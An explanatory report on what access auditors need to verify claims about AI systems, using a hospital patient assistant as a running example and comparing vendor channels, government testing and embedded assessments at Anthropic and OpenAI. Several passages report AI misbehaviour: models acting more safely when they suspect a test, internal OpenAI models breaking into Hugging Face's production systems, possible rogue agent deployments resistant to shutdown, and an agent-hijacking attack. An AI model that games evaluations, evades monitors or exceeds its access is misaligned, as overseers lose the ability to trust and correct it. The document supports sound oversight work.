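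According to Hurel and colleagues' summary, Casper and colleagues also warn that an auditor who infers causes from outputs may choose the wrong cause, because they don't know how the model's developers designed it. This problem is worse in an integrated system. If the hospital's assistant gives poorer advice to patients who write in Polish, the model may be weaker in Polish or the record search may miss Polish words. The replies could look the same in both cases, but the integrator can fix only the search.

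The opposing view is that most audits concern what a system does, which an auditor can observe from outside. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, considers what an auditor could learn about a hiring system from its training data, its training procedure, its untrained model or its trained model. The same data can produce both discriminatory and fair systems, so an auditor cannot tell from the data whether this one discriminates, but can find out by querying the trained model. *Auditing AI* compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, which doesn't require inspecting every component, and concludes that such access is often "more than enough". Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who audits algorithms, also holds that audits of outcomes need only black-box access.

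The hospital's claim that fewer than 1 booking in 1,000 is for the wrong patient concerns outcomes, so a reviewer can test it by sending realistic messages and checking the appointment book, without knowing anything about the model. But the reviewer needs to make many test bookings. If exactly 1 booking in 1,000 were wrong, a reviewer who made 1,000 test bookings would have a 37% chance of seeing no errors. With 3,000 bookings the chance falls to 5%, so 3,000 bookings without an error is roughly the least that would support the claim with 95% confidence. Cen and colleagues also suggest that a company might cap an auditor's queries, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model. With a cap of 1,000, a reviewer could not make enough test bookings to support the claim.

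Black-box access is much less useful for checking that the assistant never shows one patient's record to another, because no number of tests can prove it. But if the software restricts each search to the logged-in patient's records before the model sees anything, no prompt can get the model to fetch another patient's file through that search. The reviewer could confirm this restriction from the integrator's code and permissions. So checking the claim requires far more than black-box access to the system, but no access to the model's internals.

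That combination is common in integrated systems but tends to be overlooked in the dispute over models. Casper and colleagues ask for both white-box and outside-the-box access, and the latter is usually more valuable to a customer's reviewer. For example, a reviewer could not tell from the model's weights whether the integrator tests model changes, because that evidence is in the integrator's records. Cen and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a person who challenges a decision may want to know how it came about, and that the trained model alone may not reveal this.

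### Nine kinds of access for a whole system

Such claims, and the ways systems fail, imply that a reviewer needs nine things. Checking a claim does not always require all nine, but each can expose failures that the others would miss.

1. The deployed configuration, or a faithful copy of it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may change its routing rules for some users or at certain times of day. If the hospital's reviewer tests a copy that always uses the vendor's best model, while the live system switches to a cheaper one at night, the night-time errors will not appear in the results.

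2. End-to-end queries in volume, with the tools working in a safe environment. For the hospital this means a copy of the appointment book filled with invented patients. Without working tools, the reviewer sees the assistant announce a booking but cannot see whose name it is in. Without volume, rare errors stay hidden. Charnock and colleagues note that limits on the number of queries can prevent statistically significant results.

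3. Traces. Besides helping to locate the cause of a failure, these can show that a correct result was a near miss. The search might fetch the wrong patient's record while the model happens to ignore it, so the reply is fine and only the trace shows the error.

4. The ability to switch off each safeguard separately. Safeguards can hide a model's failures, and switching them all off at once reveals the model's behaviour but not which safeguard was doing the work. In the hospital, the filter and the nurse may catch the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones. The reviewer finds this out only by testing them separately, on invented patients.

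5. Configuration documents. These reveal conditions that a tester wouldn't think to try, such as a rule that skips the filter for messages under ten words. They also help to explain results. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a model that fails to answer dangerous questions. The system prompt can show whether it lacks the ability or is following an instruction.

6. Records of monitoring and incidents. Some failures need real users, real workloads or months of operation. The hospital's test messages won't include every way in which a frightened person describes a stroke. Incident records contain the cases that someone noticed, and the monitoring rules show what kinds of failure nobody would notice.

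7. Staff to question. Documents describe what people are supposed to do. Brundage and colleagues include interviews at AAL-2 partly to learn how staff make decisions in practice. A nurse might mention that on busy days she approves short drafts without opening the patient's record, which no document would show. Engineers are also useful before testing starts. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute asks for regular discussions with the company's technical teams, who know the system's safeguards and how to get the best performance from the model.

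8. Enough time. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they find mainly obvious vulnerabilities. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. A system may need longer for reasons unrelated to the model. If the hospital is short of nurses only at weekends, a four-week review covers four weekends.

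9. Freedom to report. If a vendor can remove findings, the reviewer may know about a failure while the people who rely on the review do not. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information for removal, but not hide poor performance, and it states whether any removal affects its conclusions. A reviewer also needs to be able to name the access that a vendor refused.

How much of each item the reviewer needs depends partly on the review's purpose. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's results from those that add independent methods or missing expertise. To confirm a result, the reviewer might rerun a sample of the integrator's tests. This requires the test questions and raw answers, but takes less time than designing new tests.

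The reviewer should settle these terms before starting. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends this for reviews of frontier developers, because a developer could otherwise restrict access after the evaluators find something worrying. The same applies to an integrator that expects to sell to other hospitals.

### What two government institutes did with deeper access

In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to test the security of ChatGPT Agent, which uses a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. OpenAI reported that CAISI found vulnerabilities, since fixed, that could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session and act as the user on other websites. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, so a tester with access to only the model could not have carried it out.

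The institutes also tested safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes several versions of the classifiers that block dangerous inputs and outputs, and the scores that the classifiers gave to messages. The companies also shared their content policies, known vulnerabilities and details of how the safeguards fit together. This helped the institutes identify weaknesses more accurately. A tester can use the scores to find a successful wording, much as with word probabilities, and the design details to see which safeguard a successful attack has to defeat next.

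Most of this access concerned the parts around the model, including the configuration documents and separate access to safeguards listed above. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. The case is good evidence that deeper access to a system can be productive without the weights. It is weaker evidence about how much access was necessary, because no equally skilled team tried the same review with only the public product.

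### When a reviewer needs the model's internals

Some claims require looking inside the model, mainly claims about what it might do in conditions the reviewer cannot reproduce, such as the claim that it does not deceive its users. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) explains that recent models can sometimes tell a test from real use and behave better when they suspect they are being tested. A good test result might then be weak evidence of how the model will behave after release.

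Reading the chain of thought is one way to check whether a model suspects it is being tested, because the model may write this down. An evaluator who can also edit the reasoning, which standard black-box access doesn't allow, can measure how much the suspicion changes the model's behavior. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with OpenAI's o3. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

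A model can also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic found signs of unwritten test awareness in the activations of its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. A reviewer with only the written reasoning would have missed most of this awareness. Apollo Research therefore proposes that evaluators of this risk get at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools and activations. It also proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. Apollo Research sells such evaluations, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the measurements from o3 and Mythos Preview support its case for access to activations.

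A reviewer needs fine-tuning access when the claim covers people who can change the model. AEF-1 recommends it where users can fine-tune the model. It also matters for a claim that a model could not help to make a weapon even if someone removed its training to refuse. Claims that a model contains no backdoor are even harder to check. Charnock and colleagues say that full information about the training data would not make up for a lack of white-box access when looking for a backdoor. Even for these claims, de facto white-box access would be enough.

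The hospital's five claims don't require any of this. The model might still recognise invented patients and behave differently with them, but the reviewer can check for this by comparing test results with records of live use. If 1 test booking in 3,000 is wrong but patients report a wrong booking every week, something differs between the test and live use. The comparison works because wrong bookings are frequent enough to notice and usually correctable, but it would be a poor method for a failure that might happen only once and kill many people.

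### The least access for the hospital's claims

For each claim, the reviewer should plan for both the access needed to support it and the access needed to reject it, which is often much less. For example, a patient with only an ordinary login who sees a stranger's test results has enough evidence to reject the claim about records.

A good model may make too few mistakes to test the claim about unsafe advice, so the reviewer should not wait for them. Clinicians can write unsafe drafts, and the integrator can insert them just before the filter. If the filter and the nurses together stop all of them, 59 drafts are enough to support the 95% figure with 95% confidence, provided the drafts resemble the model's real mistakes. The nurses should not know which drafts are planted, and no planted draft should be able to reach a real patient.

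To check the emergency claim, the reviewer needs records of when each message arrived and when a nurse first opened it. A clinician also has to read a sample of all the messages, because the system's own list of emergencies would omit any that the assistant failed to recognise. A sample can suggest, but not prove, that nurses see "every" emergency in time, so the reviewer might ask the hospital to restate the claim as a percentage.

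A reviewer needs time and the freedom to report for every claim in the table below. The hospital already controls the nurses' records, and the integrator would have to supply most of the other access.

| Claim | Least access that could support it | Enough to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 booking in 1,000 is for the wrong patient | A faithful copy of the system with a working booking tool and invented patients; at least 3,000 test bookings; a view of the appointment book | Seven or more wrong bookings in 3,000 |
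| The assistant never shows one patient's record to another | The search code and permissions; traces of which records the search opened; hostile end-to-end tests | One confirmed leak |
| The filter and the nurse together stop at least 95% of unsafe drafts | A way to insert drafts before the filter; separate results for the filter and the nurse; at least 59 unsafe drafts that clinicians have agreed on | A share of missed drafts too far above 5% to be chance |
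| A nurse sees every emergency message within ten minutes | Arrival and opening times, including nights and weekends; a clinician's reading of a sample of all messages; nurses to question | One emergency that waited longer |
| The integrator tests model changes before use | Dated records of model changes, tests and decisions; the model vendor's notices of changes; engineers to question | One change that went live untested |

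## Comparing the minimum with what vendors offer

Outsiders have five main ways to get evidence from vendors and integrators without working in their offices: the public product, an enterprise contract, published documents, researcher programmes and testing before release. Terms differ between vendors and can change with each new model, so the reviewer should get the current terms in writing and note the date.

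### The public product and the programming interface

Anyone can use a vendor's public chatbot. Vendors also sell access to their models through a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The chatbot includes the vendor's system prompt, filters and tools, but API customers add most of these themselves. A reviewer of the chatbot should therefore test the chatbot itself. The hospital's reviewer could use the API to examine the model, but the model is only one of the eight parts on the hospital's list.

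Some models are unavailable by either route. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI has restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users.

Users of an agent often see only part of what it did. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Ten gave users a detailed record of actions with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool calls. A reviewer looking for wrong bookings needs the patient number the agent sent to the booking tool, but a summary might show only that the agent booked a skin appointment.

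Word probabilities help a reviewer measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular forbidden answer once in 10,000 attempts, a reviewer who sees only finished answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With the probabilities, the reviewer could estimate the chance of that exact wording from very few requests. Charnock and colleagues list word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and fine-tuning among the kinds of access that frontier companies have previously provided. Their examples date from 2022 and 2023, so a reviewer can't assume that a current model offers any of this access.

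Vendors sometimes sell fine-tuning to ordinary customers. Charnock and colleagues mention that customers could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud. They recommend giving evaluators "unfiltered" fine-tuning, which lets the evaluator choose the training examples freely. A service that screens the examples would block one of the main experiments, training a model to stop refusing requests and then testing what it can do.

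Even simple querying can go wrong. Brundage and colleagues describe "crushingly low" rate limits (caps on how many requests a user can send in a given time) and API faults that appear only after hours of testing. Vendors have also updated models mid-evaluation, which invalidated earlier results. Some vendors switched to a weaker or compressed model without telling anyone when their computers were overloaded. A reviewer can ask for a fixed model version, but outsiders can do little to verify that they are getting it.

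If each of the hospital's 3,000 test bookings took six calls to the model, a rate limit of ten calls a minute would make the test take 30 hours. The test might also use up capacity that the integrator needs for its live customers.

A vendor's terms of use may forbid some of the tests a reviewer most needs. Researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* In the Agent Index, 18 of the 30 agents had a programme for reporting vulnerabilities, and some of these programmes paid a reward. Reviewers can send findings to such a programme, but they still have to check whether its rules allow the test they are planning.

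For example, the hospital's reviewer wants to send messages that try to extract another patient's results. The reviewer should first get written permission from both the integrator and the model vendor, then use a separate test account. If the messages led the model vendor to suspend the integrator's main account, real patients could lose the service.

### Enterprise contracts

Business customers usually get more access than the public. Their contracts can include administrator settings, activity logs and sometimes a compliance interface, which lets the customer's software retrieve records of conversations and actions. Security teams use these records to find out who did what. The records are most useful to a reviewer if they also contain the details of each tool call and filter decision.

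Buyers cannot count on being able to monitor individual runs. For many of the business products in their index, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers could do this. Twelve of the 30 agents either had no usage monitoring or only warned users who had reached a rate limit. A buyer should therefore ask for a sample log before signing and try to reconstruct one run from it.

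HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents by filling in templates, is a good example of what a customer can and cannot examine. The customer sets the agent's permissions and decides which actions need a person's approval, so a reviewer working for the customer can test both. But Breeze automatically selects a model from OpenAI, which makes it hard to keep the model fixed during a review. An outside firm tested the product's security, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results.

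Other business products give the customer more control. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between models from different providers, so a reviewer could run the same task on two models and compare the results. Several platforms for building agents offer safeguards as optional modules. A customer could switch off one module in a test copy and see which failures it had been preventing. This test covers only the safeguards the platform exposes. The model vendor may run others that neither the platform nor the customer can switch off.

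A contract also gives rights only against the company that signed it, and the hospital's contract is with the integrator. If the model vendor offers a compliance interface, only the integrator can use it.

### Published documents and what they leave out

The main document vendors publish is the system card, a report on a model or product that usually appears at release, gives test results and describes safeguards. Of the 30 agents in the index, only four had a card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model leaves out the tools and instructions that can change the model's behaviour.

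Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, 240 entries in all, and found nothing public for 135 of them (56%). The share was highest for business products, at 66%, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with all eight kinds of information, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had one each.

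| What the researchers looked for | Agents with nothing public, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results of the company's own safety tests | 25 |
| Information about testing by third parties | 23 |
| Any documented safeguards | 9 |
| Any security or compliance standard | 5 |

A buyer is therefore much more likely to find a security certificate than a safety test result. Even among the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only 4 came with any published safety evaluation of the agent, according to the AI Agent Index website.

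These figures cover only what companies published, and a company may have done tests that it didn't publish. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A business customer might get some of the missing documents by asking. The index also excludes products built for one field, such as the hospital's assistant, so it gives no disclosure rate for them.

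A second index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers the companies that train models. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36.

The fall is somewhat hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025, so the two averages come from different questions. But some companies did stop publishing things. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, more than the average did.

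Companies that sell mainly to businesses did better. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four business-focused companies scored about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power. These disclosures help answer questions about training data but would not help the hospital much.

A reviewer of a system should look past the total score to a handful of indicators. These ask whether the company publishes:

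- a policy for naming and retiring model versions, and a log of changes;
- whether it serves customers a compressed version of the model;
- the default system prompt for at least one product;
- serious security and misuse incidents;
- its policy on legal action against researchers who test in good faith.

Two companies with similar totals can differ on these points. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough on all but two of the indicators where OpenAI did, and on others where OpenAI did not. One of the two exceptions was the policy on how long the company keeps data, which a hospital would want to know.

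Most companies reported test results for their flagship models, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a high score might partly reflect questions the model had already seen.

### Researcher programmes

Some vendors give researchers free or subsidised use of their services. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* mentions Anthropic's credits for safety research and academic programmes from Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Credits pay for more queries, which helps reviewers detect rare errors, but credits alone do not give access to anything a paying customer lacks. Wan and colleagues accordingly list credits and "specialized access" as separate indicators.

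The AEF-1 standard's minimum for technical access is the ability to send open-ended queries. A researcher with credits could meet it and still be unable to see the system prompt or switch off a filter, so meeting the minimum does not mean having enough access for a particular claim.

Conditions on these programmes can include eligibility rules, geographic restrictions, time limits and publication requirements. A hospital employee who is checking a purchase may not count as a researcher. The provider can also withdraw credits at its discretion. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined twelve evaluation projects in Africa and found that teams who designed their own tests, but did not control the computers, funding and model access behind them, had at most partial independence. The sample is small and from one continent, but the same problem would apply elsewhere, because an evaluator who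 needs next year's credits has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company that grants them.

### Testing before release

A few evaluators test models before release, usually under confidential contracts. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that most evaluators still had only an ordinary user's access, and that early access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch. Charnock and colleagues surveyed published evaluation reports and found that outside evaluators had only about a week each to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found no frontier company that had given evaluators more than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice.

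Access was limited in depth as well as time. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals, written reasoning or even basic documentation about training and deployment. Companies that did share reasoning sometimes gave fixed examples instead of the reasoning behind each answer to the evaluators' own questions. The deepest arrangements that Brundage and colleagues knew of included versions of the model not trained to refuse, some confidential documents and one staff interview.

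Some companies also gave private attestations, which are formal statements on specific points. OpenAI, for example, attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. The company is responsible if an attestation proves false, but the evaluator gets no evidence to examine.

Companies often declined to promise that they would keep the evaluators' test data out of training. If a later model has been trained on the questions, its score is no longer good evidence of what it can do, and the evaluators have to write new questions. Google DeepMind frequently mentioned outside testers without naming them, so a customer could not ask those testers what access they had.

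### METR's pilot with four developers

Four companies went much further a few weeks later. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that had a four-week assessment window. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents the companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

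Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that companies privately told METR about incidents in which agents had misbehaved.

The companies' information about how the models were built was especially valuable because it showed METR that none of their most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. Tests of outputs could probably only have suggested this. The finding supported METR's view that monitoring the written reasoning was likely to work, since an agent planning something difficult would have to leave a record. METR combined this with other evidence, including one researcher's embedded work at Anthropic.

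METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against attempts to shut them down. It said its broad, deep access allowed it to state this limit without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

The terms gave METR more independence than usual. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. But METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to hold companies robustly to account, for several reasons:

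- A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not announce this. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.
- Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies.

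METR said that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected its decisions. The companies' option to leave silently is the most serious of these limits, because companies with more to hide have more reason to use it. The redactions are less worrying for the main conclusion, because METR saw the information before the companies removed it and stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report noted it.

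The pilot is good evidence that developers can share raw reasoning and internal information with outsiders when they choose to. But it involved one evaluator with an established reputation and concerned the companies' internal use of AI, so it did not give a customer's reviewer a way to get the same access.

### When the integrator lacks the evidence too

The company that reviewers of an integrated system deal with may not have the evidence either. Staufer and colleagues compared three agents. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of ChatGPT Agent, and can see how people use it. Perplexity makes the browser that its agent, Comet, runs in, so it has direct access to that environment. HubSpot controls how Breeze coordinates its work, but customers may design the agents, and licensing terms may limit how much of their use HubSpot can see. All three companies have little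 control over the outside tools and websites that their agents use.

The platform and the customer build the finished agent together in a product like Breeze. The customer has no way to inspect the model, and the platform cannot anticipate every use of the agent. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators who read only the model's documentation may be falsely reassured.

Suppose a hospital patient sends a message that describes chest pain and mentions an overdose, and the assistant returns an empty draft. The hospital's records show that the nurse received no draft to read. The integrator's log shows that its software sent the message to the model vendor and got an empty answer back. The model might have refused to answer, or the vendor's filter might have blocked the message because it mentioned an overdose. Only the model vendor can tell which, but it has no contract with the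 hospital and does not know that the message came from a patient with chest pain.

Even if each company honestly answered every question about its own part, the hospital would still not know how often this happens. To find out, someone has to match the three sets of records, for instance by giving each message an identifier that all three companies log. The integrator can best arrange this because it has contracts with both other companies.

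Almost all the agents in the index rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a thorough review of one model could inform the reviews of many products. Staufer and colleagues make this point, and also note that a fault in one of those models could affect many products. But a shared review of the model would not have found the empty draft, which depends on a particular filter, a particular message and how the integrator's software handles an empty answer.

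### The nine kinds of access against the five channels

The table compares the nine kinds of access with what someone reviewing a vendor's own product usually got through each channel in 2025 and 2026. For a product like the hospital's, the enterprise contract is with the integrator, and the model vendor's other channels cover only the model. The last column includes METR's pilot as well as testing before release.

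| What the reviewer needs | Public product or API | Enterprise contract | Published documents | Researcher programme | Testing arranged with the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed configuration or a faithful copy | Partly | Supplied | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| End-to-end queries in volume, with safe tools | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Traces | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly |
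| Separate control of each safeguard | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Configuration documents | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly |
| Monitoring and incident records | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly |
| Staff to question | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Enough time | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Partly | Partly |
| Freedom to report | Partly | Partly | Supplied | Partly | Partly |

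Six of the nine requirements are not fully met by any channel. Only the enterprise contract and testing arranged with the vendor have no "absent" entries, and very few reviewers can get the arranged testing. Published documents let the reviewer take as long as necessary and write anything about them, but they contain nothing to test. "Partly" covers a wide range of access. For staff, it might mean a long technical meeting or an email from the sales department.

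The hospital can check one of its five claims, the one about emergency messages, with its own records and staff. Three others depend on the integrator. An ordinary contract may not include the test copy needed to check the booking claim. The alternative is a supervised trial on real patients, in which a clerk checks every booking before it takes effect. At 200 bookings a day, the trial would cover 3,000 bookings in 15 days. Checking the claims about patients' records and unsafe advice requires the integrator's code and help from its engineers. Model access like METR's would not replace any of this.

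The fifth claim, that the integrator tests model changes before use, needs evidence from both companies. The integrator can show its test records, but it can test only the changes it knows about. If the model vendor switches to a compressed model when demand is high and doesn't announce it, the integrator could follow its own procedure and still serve patients with a model it never tested. Unless the model vendor agrees to announce every change, the reviewer can at most support the narrower claim that the integrator tests the model changes it has been told about.

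## What evaluators working inside a developer can see

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began hosting embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work in the company's offices. These evaluators can examine what no public interface shows, such as which of its own AI agents the company monitors and what staff did after the last monitoring alarm.

### Systems, staff and documents

Embedded evaluators can question the company's staff, read its records and use its systems, including monitoring software, source code, unreleased models and sandboxes (closed environments in which agents run). They can test a safeguard where it operates. A company could build a copy for remote evaluators, but its real systems change constantly, and the evaluators would struggle to tell whether the copy was still accurate. Embedded evaluators can also follow an alarm from start to finish to find out whether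 the monitor detects bad behaviour, whether the alert reaches a person, and whether that person acts in time.

Evaluators can ask engineers where they see gaps, or attend the meeting where it's decided whether a model is ready for use. But employees may censor themselves, or move sensitive conversations where the evaluators can't observe them.

Records let evaluators check what the company says about itself. For example, a company might report that its monitor catches nearly all attacks, while the test records show that the testers tried only weak ones. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, most assessments will probably need all three sources, so that evaluators can check each against the others.

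It recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who work on making models pursue the goals their developers intend. Evaluators should also get anything else they ask for, unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. This standard is practical because outsiders can't list everything they need before they know what exists. But if a company keeps something from its own risk team, evaluators with equal access won't see it either.

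The case for having evaluators work inside developers became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI models in internal tests broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this problem arose long before any release, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Other risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models, for example on whether its monitors cover every agent.

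### Three assessments inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. The researcher found flaws, at least one of which METR described as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that inside access can reveal problems that outside tests would miss. But one person could cover only part of the monitoring, so the assessment provides little evidence about the rest.

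In July and August, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to two more visits after early drafts of their report revealed gaps. Being there let them ask how OpenAI had compiled the data they were analysing and request a fuller set of transcripts. One of the main motivations they identified for the models' behaviour was a drive to understand how the models' work was scored.

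The investigators could not query the model involved, so they could not test this explanation directly, for instance by giving the model the same task without a score. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There were so many transcripts that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Of the nine kinds of access a reviewer needs, they had traces and staff to question but lacked queries and enough time.

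METR returned to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

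METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The multiple fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

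Readers can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its main conclusions about risk. METR could share those conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

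METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that the same access included a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. An outsider with only the public version would not have known how close the company thought it was to that threshold.

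### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team with "ongoing access", including desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk teams. Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team had started work with employee-level access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, quotes the main terms. Six METR researchers get roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues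 who work on alignment risks. It compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, although Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank can't decline its examiners.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Each has a narrower subject than METR has at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the details:

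- Apollo Research is to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is to analyse training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
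- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its arrangement, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size and length of its project.

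| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people; Anthropic has promised ongoing access | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Covert subversion by models | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents |
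| What the company may redact | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |

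The categories of information Anthropic may redact include customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These redaction terms are narrower than those for the assessment of research acceleration, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR began that assessment two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. It isn't yet clear whether readers will see more of the evidence in METR's next reports.

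OpenAI may also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay can give a company time to fix a vulnerability before attackers learn of it, but customers keep using the affected product in the meantime.

OpenAI's most serious restriction on Transluce is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. OpenAI will give Transluce access to at least one such model. If that model deceived its testers and the released models did not, Transluce could publish only the reassuring results from the released models. The full findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will read them.

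Apollo Research's rule about conversations could matter just as much. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo Research can report the gap if it can find it in the logs. If the logs are outside its scope, it needs a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo Research can say so publicly and explain how this limits the conclusions.

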